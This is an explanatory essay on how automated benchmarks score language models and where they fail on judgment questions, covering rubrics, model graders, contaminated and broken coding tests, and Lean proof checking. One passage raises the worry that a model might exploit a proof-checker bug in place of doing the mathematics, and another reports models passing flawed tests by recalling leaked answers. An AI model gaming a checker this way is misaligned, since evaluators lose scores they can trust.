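# Where automated benchmarks work for language models, and where they fail on questions of judgment

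## How a language model's answer is scored, and what makes a question one of judgment

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text and writes an answer when someone gives it a question or an instruction. The companies that build these models, and the governments and businesses that use them, want to know how good the answers are. They usually measure this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for scoring the model's answers. A benchmark is automated when no person has to read each answer to score it.

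*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, divides a benchmark into the ability its makers want to measure, the task that stands in for that ability, and the metric that turns answers into numbers. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the ability is multi-step reasoning, the task is solving grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer matches the stored one.

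Automated scoring is attractive because a program can grade ten thousand answers as easily as ten, and it applies the same procedure to every model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, notes both advantages in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It also warns that automation pushes evaluators towards qualities that a machine can score, which may not be the ones they care about. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends automated benchmarks to organisations short of time, expertise or resources in its notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, but says that they cannot meet every aim.

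How much the warning matters depends on the question. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how much paracetamol, a common painkiller, an adult may take in a day. She could look this up. *Paracetamol for adults*, a page from Britain's National Health Service, sets the limit at eight 500 mg tablets (4 g) in 24 hours and notes that people who weigh less than 50 kg may need a lower dose.

Now suppose she asks whether her frail 80-year-old father should have the operation his surgeon has offered. (A frail person has little physical reserve, so any illness or operation is harder on them.) She can't find the answer on a web page. Wilkinson (2026), in *Frailty*, an article for surgeons, advises starting from what matters most to the patient, and notes that not everyone will want or need surgery to get it. Tsang, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Patient experiences and outcomes from a novel multidisciplinary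 preoperative shared decision-making clinic*, describe 71 patients, 69% of them frail, who faced this choice at an Australian hospital. Forty-six decided for surgery and 25 against. About 14 months later the researchers reached 24 of them by telephone, and regret was low whether or not the patient had had the operation. Only seven of the 24 had gone without it, and 17 of the original 71 had died, so this is weak evidence that everyone chose well, but it does suggest that a sensible patient can choose either option.

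### From matching a string to reading as an expert

Exact matching, in which a program compares the model's answer with a stored one, requires the least judgment. It is also the most common method. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% use it at least in part and 41% use nothing else. If the stored answer is "4 g", an answer of "4 g" scores one and "5 g" scores zero. "Eight 500 mg tablets" also scores zero, though it is the same dose, unless the benchmark's makers have listed that wording too or made the question multiple choice. The caution about body weight adds nothing to the score. For the question about the operation, the makers would have to store "yes" or "no", and with either one, advice that suited many of the patients in the Australian clinic would score zero. The rest of the answer, which is the valuable part, would not affect the score.

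A program can also test an answer without comparing it to a fixed wording. Programmers do this with unit tests, small checks that a piece of code gives the right output for a given input. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) lists unit tests and mathematical solvers among the fast ways to verify a model's work that take little computing. For the paracetamol question, a program could extract the number and unit, convert to milligrams and compare the result with 4,000, so that both correct wordings pass. For the operation question, it could confirm that the answer mentions a risk of death and that the percentages add up, but it could not determine whether the risk is worth taking. Fixed-answer scoring consists of exact matching and program tests.

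Comparison with a reference text gives an answer partial credit for resembling one that a person wrote. The crudest version counts shared words, so it can score a dangerous answer above a correct one. If the reference is "Do not take more than 8 tablets in 24 hours", an answer that replaces 8 with 18 shares nine of the ten words and scores 90%, although that dose would put the reader in hospital. "The limit is 4 g a day" is correct but shares no words with the reference. Later measures such as BERTScore compare the meanings of words, which helps with paraphrase. Even so, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts BERTScore's usual correlation with human ratings at only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the two rise and fall exactly together. If the reference for the operation is a geriatrician's letter advising against surgery, a well-argued case for surgery starts at a disadvantage.

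A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with points attached, and applying it requires a grader that can read. In automated scoring, the grader is a second language model, called a model grader or LLM judge, which receives the answer and the criteria in its instructions. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the grader gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion instead of one overall impression, and each question can have its own criteria. A rubric for the operation might give four points for asking what the father wants most, three for explaining what happens without surgery, and three for stating the chance of death or lasting dependence. An answer that omits only what happens without surgery scores 7 out of 10. A rubric for the paracetamol question can reward the advice about body weight, or a warning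 that other medicines may contain the same drug. But someone had to decide that asking about the father's wishes is worth four points rather than eight, and an answer can earn all ten points and still recommend surgery for a bad reason that no criterion covers.

In preference scoring, a person or a model reads two answers and picks the better one, without using the list. In *ResearchQA* (2025), experts saw the answers side by side in random order and could choose left, right, a tie or "both bad". *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena compares language models using large numbers of such human choices. People often agree more readily on which of two answers is better than on a mark for each. But a preference only ranks the answers, so a wrong one can win. "5 g" may beat "8 g" because it is closer to the correct dose, even though both are wrong. The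 "both bad" option exists for such cases. When both doses are correct, the choice depends on tone, length or helpful extras. For the question about the operation, the scorer can judge the whole answer without first writing down what makes one good, but a scorer who favours surgery may pick the answer that favours it too.

Expert review relies most on the scorer's own judgment. In *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management*, two blinded specialists rated several models' advice on drugs that prevent blood clots around surgery. They scored the advice for 100 scenarios on a scale from 1 (completely inappropriate) to 5 (fully appropriate). An expert adds little on the paracetamol question, because the answer can be checked against the number 4,000. On the question about the operation, though, an expert may notice an error that nobody thought to list, such as assuming that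 the father wants to live as long as possible. Experts also disagree, so the mark may depend on who gives it. *Frailty and Colorectal Surgery* reports a study in which surgeons considered 18 invented cases, and in several of them fewer than 85% agreed on whether to operate.

Cost rises steeply along this range. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives rough figures for scoring a thousand answers: about a cent by exact matching, 10 to 50 dollars with a model grader, and more than a thousand dollars with human graders, who also take days.

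### Steady scores and meaningful ones

Measurement theory, which psychologists and political scientists developed for abstract qualities such as personality, separates two ways a score can go wrong. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how well it captures the intended quality. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity.

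A scorer can be reliable without measuring how good an answer is. Suppose a program gives any answer about the operation one point for each use of the word "risk", up to five. It always gives the same answer the same score, so it is perfectly reliable. But an answer that repeats "risk" five times and never mentions the father's wishes gets full marks, while a careful answer that says "the chance of dying" instead gets zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that reliability is necessary but not sufficient, since a benchmark can reproduce its score indefinitely while leaving out part of what it should cover.

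In *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, 228 anaesthetists from Denmark, England and India graded 20 invented patients on a standard scale of how ill a person is before surgery, and the researchers took the most common grade for each patient as the consensus. Four language models then graded the same patients nine times. Claude 4 Sonnet gave the same grade every time for all 20 patients and matched the consensus on 17. ChatGPT-5.2 varied its grade for two patients and matched the consensus on 18. A difference of one patient is too small to rank the models, but Claude 4 Sonnet's results show that a model can be fully consistent and still disagree with the consensus. The mismatches were also concentrated in cases where the anaesthetists themselves were split, and in those cases it is hard to say that the model was wrong.

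Validity is harder to check than reliability, which anyone can test by repeating the measurement, because it requires an independent idea of what the right result would be. Bean and colleagues found that only 53% of benchmark papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did. Of the papers that defined the ability being measured, nearly half used a contested definition.

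### What can be missing

Scoring gets difficult when there is no known answer, no agreement on what a good answer would be, or no easy way to check one. People often call all three problems "subjective", but each can occur without the others.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Mathematicians have worked on it for more than a century without knowing whether it is true, but they agree that a proof or a disproof would settle it. Such a question has an accepted standard for judging an answer even while the answer is unknown. Whether a particular chemical causes cancer, another of the paper's examples, can also be investigated by accepted methods, though they are slow and expensive. By contrast, a panel of doctors deciding whether to recommend an operation might not agree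 even with unlimited time.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) puts part of this into symbols. If *X* is the question and *Y* the answer, *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains given the question. In a fully verifiable task *H*(*Y*|*X*) = 0, because the question fixes the answer. Where uncertainty remains, it can come from missing context, δ<sub>r</sub>, or from disagreement between people, δ<sub>u</sub>. Adding the missing facts is enough to fix the answer if δ<sub>u</sub> is zero, but not if it is above zero.

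The daily dose of paracetamol is fully verifiable for a typical adult. For someone who may weigh 45 kg, context is missing, and the first step is to ask for it. The question about the operation also lacks context, since the woman has not said what her father wants or how well his heart works. *Variability in clinicians' understanding and reported methods of identifying high-risk surgical patients* cites research in which surgeons facing the same objective risk differed in how likely they were to recommend surgery. That does not quite isolate δ<sub>u</sub>, the disagreement that would remain if everyone had the missing context, because surgeons given the same risk may still know different things about the patient. But even two surgeons who knew the risk and the father's wishes could differ over how many extra months of life would justify a likely loss of independence, and a medical test could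 not settle that disagreement.

A judgment task is one where there is no agreed answer to compare a response with, and the quality of the response depends on how it weighs reasons, evidence and drawbacks. A contested question is one on which informed people disagree and which no accepted method settles. This is close to what Cooper and colleagues call a conceptual question, which has no accessible true answer and no widely accepted way of resolving it, but on which people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether free will exists is contested no matter who asks. Advice to the frail father is always a judgment task, but it is contested only if doctors who know the same facts and the same wishes still disagree.

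In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) gave six models four hospital decisions that require judgment, such as whether to transfuse blood at a borderline reading, and asked each model five times. Because these decisions have no single correct recommendation, the researchers measured how much the recommendations varied within each model and between models. This method can show that a model contradicts itself, but it can't distinguish good advice from consistently poor advice.

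Researchers disagree about how to handle tasks of this kind. Some think benchmarks should keep to questions with checkable answers and assess judgment indirectly, for instance through calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Others think a capable model with a good rubric can do the grading, provided that people check its scores against human ones. A third group thinks specialists have to read the answers themselves, even though this is slow and expensive, as the research institute RAND notes.

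## The case for fixed answers

Stored answers and program tests are attractive mainly because people who distrust each other can still agree on the score. If the stored dose is 4 g and a model writes 5 g, the model's developer and its competitors will both mark the answer wrong, this year and next. Scoring is also inexpensive, and a confident tone or extra length doesn't raise the score. Anyone who suspects that a stored answer is wrong can look at it, dispute it and, if they are right, correct it for every model at once.

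Anyone can also calculate the score's margin of error. A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its makers could have asked, so a model that would get 70% of all of them right will score slightly higher or lower on any one sample. With *n* questions and a proportion *p* correct, the standard error, the typical size of that variation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 70% on 1,000 questions, it is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or about 1.45 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 2.8 points, so the model's true rate probably lies between 67.2% and 72.8%. With 100 questions, the margin would be about 9 points, and halving it would take four times as many questions.

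If two models answer separate sets of 1,000 questions, their scores must differ by about 4 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Evaluators can detect smaller gaps by giving both models the same questions and looking only at those where one succeeds and the other fails.

All this accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn. A thousand badly chosen questions give a precise measurement of the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators and that uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Most benchmark papers omit even the simple calculation, since only 16% of those in the review gave uncertainty estimates or ran statistical tests.

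### Progress that showed up in the scores

Scores on some recent fixed-answer benchmarks have risen by more than sampling error can explain. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by making moves. The software detects when a level is complete, so nobody has to judge the play. If a typical successful human needs *h* moves for a level and the model needs *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Squaring the ratio was a choice, and without it the first model would get 50%, but the formula is public, so anyone who prefers a different one can recalculate the scores.

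Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. In March 2026 the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* list its successor, GPT-6.2, at 100% in November, again with software adapted to OpenAI's models. The foundation had expected people to need fewer moves than models, even in games that a model could finish. With its reasoning preserved, though, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human on 96% of levels, a result that is hard to attribute to a grader's taste.

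The two set-ups show how much a fixed-answer score depends on details outside the questions. Both used the same games and scoring rule, with the model at maximum effort, but changing the software alone raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%. Such a score is repeatable only if the evaluator also reports how the model was run.

Results in theoretical physics are harder to score than those of a puzzle game. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked specialists for 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. Physicists often write such results as formulas, and the same formula can take many forms. The researchers could have had a second model decide whether two formulas matched, but they thought this would add errors. Instead, they gave the models specific values to put into the formulas, so that the answers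 would be numbers. For example, the models had to calculate the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into photons inside a solid for two particular axion masses. The researchers could then compare the models' numbers directly with the stored answers.

GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50 problems correctly, at about $2.33 per problem. Weaker models made mistakes that fluent writing could hide. One problem required adapting published equations from five dimensions to four, and two models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Someone skimming a plausible derivation might miss that mistake, but it makes the final number wrong.

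With only 50 problems, a score of 49 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 90% to nearly 100%. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, all of them among the 49 that Astra solved, so the two models differed on three. If they were equally good, there would still be a one in four chance that the same model solved all three. Chandra and colleagues also ran each model only once. Their results are therefore weak grounds for ranking the top two, though they leave little doubt that both are well ahead of the two open-weight models, which solved 27 and 21.

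### What a proof checker guarantees

The strictest fixed test is in mathematics. In a formal proof, a computer has checked every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks them. The person who sets the problem writes only the statement, without a solution, and the kernel accepts any valid proof of it, including one that no human has thought of. This removes the common complaint that fixed answers penalise good solutions for being unexpected.

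It also lets the method work on very hard problems. In September 2026 a model at Anthropic finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last remaining item on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems to formalize. This completed what *FLT* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena, calls a 20-year-old benchmark. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had still been open in 2025. Lean's users certified the proof within a day, although at 17 million lines it was too long for anyone to read in that time.

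*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) sets out what the communities had to establish. First, the formal statement had to match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. The code also had to compile, and the theorem it proved had to be exactly Mathlib's statement. The communities used two independent comparison tools to confirm the match. Finally, the proof had to be valid, and several separately written checkers found that it was. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) adds that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that quietly assumes what it was supposed to show.

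The separate checkers matter because a kernel is software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. A second program by a different author is unlikely to share such a mistake, and two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Some people have worried that a model might look for a bug in Lean instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, calls this theoretical in *Riemann con leche* (2026) because he has not seen a model try it unless someone asked it to.

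A harder problem is that the statement the computer checks may not be the one people care about. The kernel checks that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the conclusion is the theorem in the paper's title. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and around 45% of them came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on a social network, the post reports 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a later corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would have wrongly assumed that the computer had checked the main result.

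For the Riemann hypothesis, this gap was small because the statement is short, famous and older than the proof. The gap grows when the same model writes both the proof and the formal statement, because an expert then has to compare the formal statement with the original, though that is far less to read than the proof. A proof checker also doesn't measure whether a proof is useful to mathematicians. Lean's leaderboard for AI systems accepts any correct solution and, by its own description, is not meant to measure whether the code is readable or reusable.

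### Right answers in philosophy

Even in philosophy, some questions have fixed answers, such as what a given decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects you to also take an open box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because it treats your choice as evidence of what the predictor foresaw. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because it considers only what your choice can cause, and the boxes' contents are already set.

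Philosophers who disagree about which decision theory is right still agree about what each one recommends in Newcomb's problem, because anyone can calculate it. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. On the evidential view, taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. If a model answers that evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes, its answer is wrong, whichever theory is true.

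According to Epoch AI, which tracks benchmark results, DTBench from the research organisation Redwood Research has 407 multiple-choice capability questions, which have objectively correct answers, and 130 attitude questions, on which experts can differ. The attitude questions do not count towards the score. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of both types from a set of Newcomb-like questions. The capability example is whether someone should wear a sleep mask to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the attitude example is whether to cooperate with an exact copy of yourself in a game where each player gains by betraying the other.

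*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, answered 98% of the capability questions correctly. Random guessing would score 40%, because many questions have only two or three options, so the model scored well above chance. A second expert had independently checked every answer in the key, and the model's score is further evidence that the key is sound. The model and the key differ on only about eight questions, so few of the key's answers can be wrong unless the model made the same mistakes.

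This extends fixed-answer scoring. It shows that a model can follow difficult arguments about unfamiliar situations, which is part of what people want from a philosophical adviser. The makers did this by building the contested premise into the question or leaving it out of the score. The 98% does not show which theory the model would act on, or whether it would have good reasons for doing so.

### Leaked questions and tests that reject good work

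The record is worse in software, where automatic tests seem most natural. SWE-bench takes problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, together with the fixes that programmers wrote. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. Many of the original problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. Those 500 became SWE-bench Verified, a standard measure of coding ability.

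In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because an earlier model, o3, had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix need not have. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a model that wrote an equally good function under another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that was not in the problem description. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

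The auditors looked where they expected trouble, so the 59.4% can't be taken as the error rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems they found among those 138 make up at least 16% of the full 500. A model that failed those 82 and solved every other problem would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the gap to a perfect score that developers were still trying to close may therefore have been due to bad tests.

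Models do pass some of the bad tests, probably because of contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify, and in its reasoning the model recalled roughly when the parameter had appeared in the project's release notes. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identification number of another problem, reproduced details of the description and of the human fix, including line numbers. The auditors had another model spend up to 15 turns eliciting such details, so their examples show exposure to particular problems but don't measure how many points that exposure adds to a score. Bad tests and contamination also make each other worse, because when a test demands an arbitrary name, a model that has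 seen the answer passes while one that only solves the problem fails.

OpenAI told developers to use a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that, in two separate reviews, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken. Some of the tests were too lenient this time and passed incomplete fixes. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and retracted its recommendation. If between 66% and 73% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must be getting at least 8 to 14 points of its score from broken ones.

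Answer keys can also be wrong. When Chandra and colleagues first marked GPT-6 Astra's physics, they counted several more errors than the one in the final tally. They took these back to the specialists who had written the problems, and each time the specialist found a subtle mistake in their own solution and Astra's answer turned out to be right. An automated analysis after the final runs also found two problems whose wording left a convention open, so the researchers changed the key to allow for the conventions the models had chosen. The specialists rechecked their solutions only because the model disagreed with them, so if it had made the same mistake, the error would have stayed in the key.

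Bean and colleagues give some idea of how common the habits behind such faults are. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 specialists reviewed the rest and kept 445. About 43% of the benchmarks reused material from earlier ones, which raises the risk that models have already seen it. Nearly a third used questions generated by a language model, and fewer than one in ten set complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, closely. They judged it largely sound but noted that models do markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because the originals had leaked.

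These counts describe how researchers build benchmarks and do not measure how many answers are wrong. They also involve some judgment. When two specialists coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most influential.

### Whether the faults can be repaired

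Defenders of fixed answers can reply that these are faults in particular benchmarks, and that people found them because there was something definite to check. The physicists could redo their calculations, and any programmer can see that `get_annotation` is missing from the description, whereas a dispute about a grader's overall impression can rarely be settled so clearly.

Contamination can also be reduced, most simply by keeping the questions secret. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones for testing. *PHYRD* (2026), which presents a set of theoretical physics problems, describes a plan to add dated problems from newly published research, so that evaluators can test a model on work that appeared after its training. Secrecy has limits, however. The earlier ARC benchmarks also had private test questions, yet Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own code for colours in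 its reasoning, although the instructions had not mentioned it. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a developer can generate millions of puzzles that resemble the public examples and train a model on them. If the private questions are of the same type, the model has in effect practised for them, even if none has leaked. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are therefore deliberately different from the public ones.

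Remembering an answer is also different from knowing the subject. With web search switched off, Astra still solved 46 of the 50 physics problems, many of which need formulas from published papers. It had evidently memorised much of the literature, as physicists do, but none of the answers had been public as far as the researchers could tell.

The software benchmarks are the best evidence against the reply. SWE-bench Verified was meant to fix SWE-bench, and SWE-Bench Pro was meant to improve on Verified, but after both attempts about three tasks in ten were broken. OpenAI attributes this to where the tests came from. Programmers had written them to confirm one specific change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and had never meant them to define what every correct solution must do. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks for testing models. That should help, but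 a short request in ordinary language will always leave some details open, and the test writers will have to settle them or leave them untested. Even flawless tests would not show that a project's maintainers would accept the code.

Repair is also expensive. Scoring an answer costs almost nothing, but OpenAI needed at least six engineers for each problem in its first audit, and the ARC Prize Foundation set up a game studio and tested about 500 people. Leading models then went from under 1% to 99.9% on the resulting test in about six months. A team that spends this much on a fixed test may be able to use it to distinguish the best models for only a short time. Models can now do part of the checking, as they did for SWE-Bench Pro, which should lower the cost.

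Repairing a benchmark can't give an answer to a question that doesn't have one. The evidence is mixed for the usual response, that success on checkable questions is a fair sign of judgment elsewhere. Cooper and colleagues found that models scoring near the maximum on DTBench's capability questions were still well below it when judging the quality of arguments. Chandra and colleagues note that in physics, a calculation with a checkable answer comes only after someone has built a theory and decided what to ask of it. In their experience, which they admit they can't quantify, current models are poor at choosing questions and at switching to a better one when the first proves too hard. A separate difficulty is that a bad argument can still produce a correct final number.

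Fixed-answer scoring works when an accepted method settles the question and the test accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones. The answer should be hard to guess, and the model should not have seen it beforehand, unless the evaluator wants to measure recall. The test also has to include enough questions to detect the difference at issue, and correctness has to be what the user cares about. The paracetamol question meets these conditions once its makers allow for different units. For the frail father, a program could compare the risk of death that a model gives with published figures. An evaluator could even use DTBench's method and write the father's priorities into the question, asking which option suits him better if he values his independence above a longer life and surgery threatens it more than waiting does. That version has a fixed answer, but his daughter did not supply those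 premises, and she mostly needs help finding out whether they are true.

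## The case for grading by a second model

The woman asking about her father needs several paragraphs of advice, and much of what people want from a language model is similar, such as an explanation, a plan or a second opinion. A benchmark can't grade such answers by matching them to a stored one, and having a person read them takes time. In early experiments for *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which models try to reproduce published AI research, experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt against a detailed rubric.

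A second language model can read and grade the answers instead. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a way to combine a human reader's grasp of meaning with the speed of a word-matching formula. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which a simple grader with a rubric did at least as well as more complicated methods.

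A model may be able to grade answers that it could not have written itself, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve takes a minute to check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search, since a writer has to find a good answer among a vast number of possible ones, while a grader only has to assess the one in front of it. Similarly, people can often pick a name from a list when they can't recall it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites evidence that language models can prefer a stronger model's answers to their own without being able to match them, which is the ability a grader needs.

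Unlike a sudoku check, which is exact, a verdict on medical advice is an estimate. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that choosing answers by such estimates raises their expected quality without guaranteeing that any particular one is right. This is less of a problem for a benchmark than for a patient, because a benchmark averages over hundreds of answers, so the grader's random errors largely cancel out. A consistent preference, such as one for longer answers, still skews the average.

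### From a rubric to a score

Someone, usually an expert, writes a rubric for a task. Once the model has completed the task, the evaluator sends the grader a prompt containing the model's answer and a criterion from the rubric. In *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, the grader must return only yes or no to whether the answer meets the criterion. A program then adds up the points for all the criteria.

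You and colleagues write the grader's verdict as *ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*), where *x* is the answer and *C* is everything else in the prompt. An ordinary grader has only *x*, *C* and what it learned in training. If a criterion requires "the correct risk of death" without giving the figure, the grader has to supply the figure from its training. Some newer graders can look up a guideline or run code before deciding, but the survey finds that they improve results unevenly.

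The usual score is the points earned divided by the points available:

score = Σ *r*<sub>i</sub>*p*<sub>i</sub> / Σ max(0, *p*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the number of points for criterion *i*, and *r*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Harmful content has negative points, which lower the top of the fraction but don't count towards the points available. Suppose an answer about the father's operation asks good questions but ends by insisting on surgery:

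| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the father wants most | 4 | yes | 4 |
| Explains what is likely to happen without surgery | 3 | no | 0 |
| States the chance of death or lasting dependence | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Suggests a geriatrician's opinion | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Calls surgery the only responsible choice | −4 | yes | −4 |

The answer earns 5 of the 12 available points, or 42%. Without the last claim it would have scored 75%.

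*MoReBench* uses a different formula, which also gives credit for avoiding harmful content. With this formula, the same answer gets 9 points out of 16, or 56%, and a blank page gets 4 out of 16, or 25%, because it contains nothing harmful. Under the first formula, a blank page would score zero. So would a purely harmful answer if the evaluator raises negative scores to zero, as HealthBench, a medical benchmark, does with its average. Percentages from two rubric benchmarks are therefore comparable only if their formulas match.

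Some evaluators add a pass mark. *FrontierScience* (2026) uses GPT-5 to grade answers to its research questions. Each question has a 10-point rubric, with some points for intermediate steps. An answer needs seven points to count as a success, so one with six counts the same as one with none.

Adding up points also assumes that each criterion matters independently of the others. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) points out that a weighted sum can't easily express alternatives, dependencies or conditions that override everything else. For example, an evaluator might accept either a geriatrician's opinion or a second surgeon's, or might want to fail any answer that pressures the family, however good the rest is. The paper's rubrics are short computer programs, which can include such rules and which anyone can inspect.

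### One answer, two answers or a reference

A grader can also work without a list of criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of using one: scoring a single answer, choosing the better of two, and grading with a reference solution in the prompt.

Scoring answers individually requires the fewest verdicts, one per answer. But the grader may give two slightly different answers the same mark, and its marks may shift when the evaluator replaces it with a newer model. Comparing answers in pairs is more sensitive to small differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 models to 4,950 for 100.

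A reference answer helps most when a wrong answer could mislead the grader. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, pairs of answers to 10 maths questions, in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials it accepted an incorrect answer as correct, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to six. Having it solve the problem without seeing the answers, then adding its solution to the grading prompt, reduced them to three. So when a grader is shown a plausible mistake, recognising a correct answer is not always easier than producing one.

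The same paper made model grading popular. Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, chose between pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Random choices would have agreed 50% of the time without ties and 33% with them. GPT-4's agreement with humans was about 70% for models of similar quality and nearly 100% for models far apart in quality.

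MT-Bench also detected an improvement that fixed-answer tests had missed. Training a small model, LLaMA-7B, on about 3,000 good conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. People would have noticed the improvement at once, because the original model often rambled or repeated itself. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, though, that such training may teach a style that GPT-4 rates highly. The humans in the study were expressing preferences too, so their agreement with GPT-4 doesn't show that either was right.

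### How good the grader has to be

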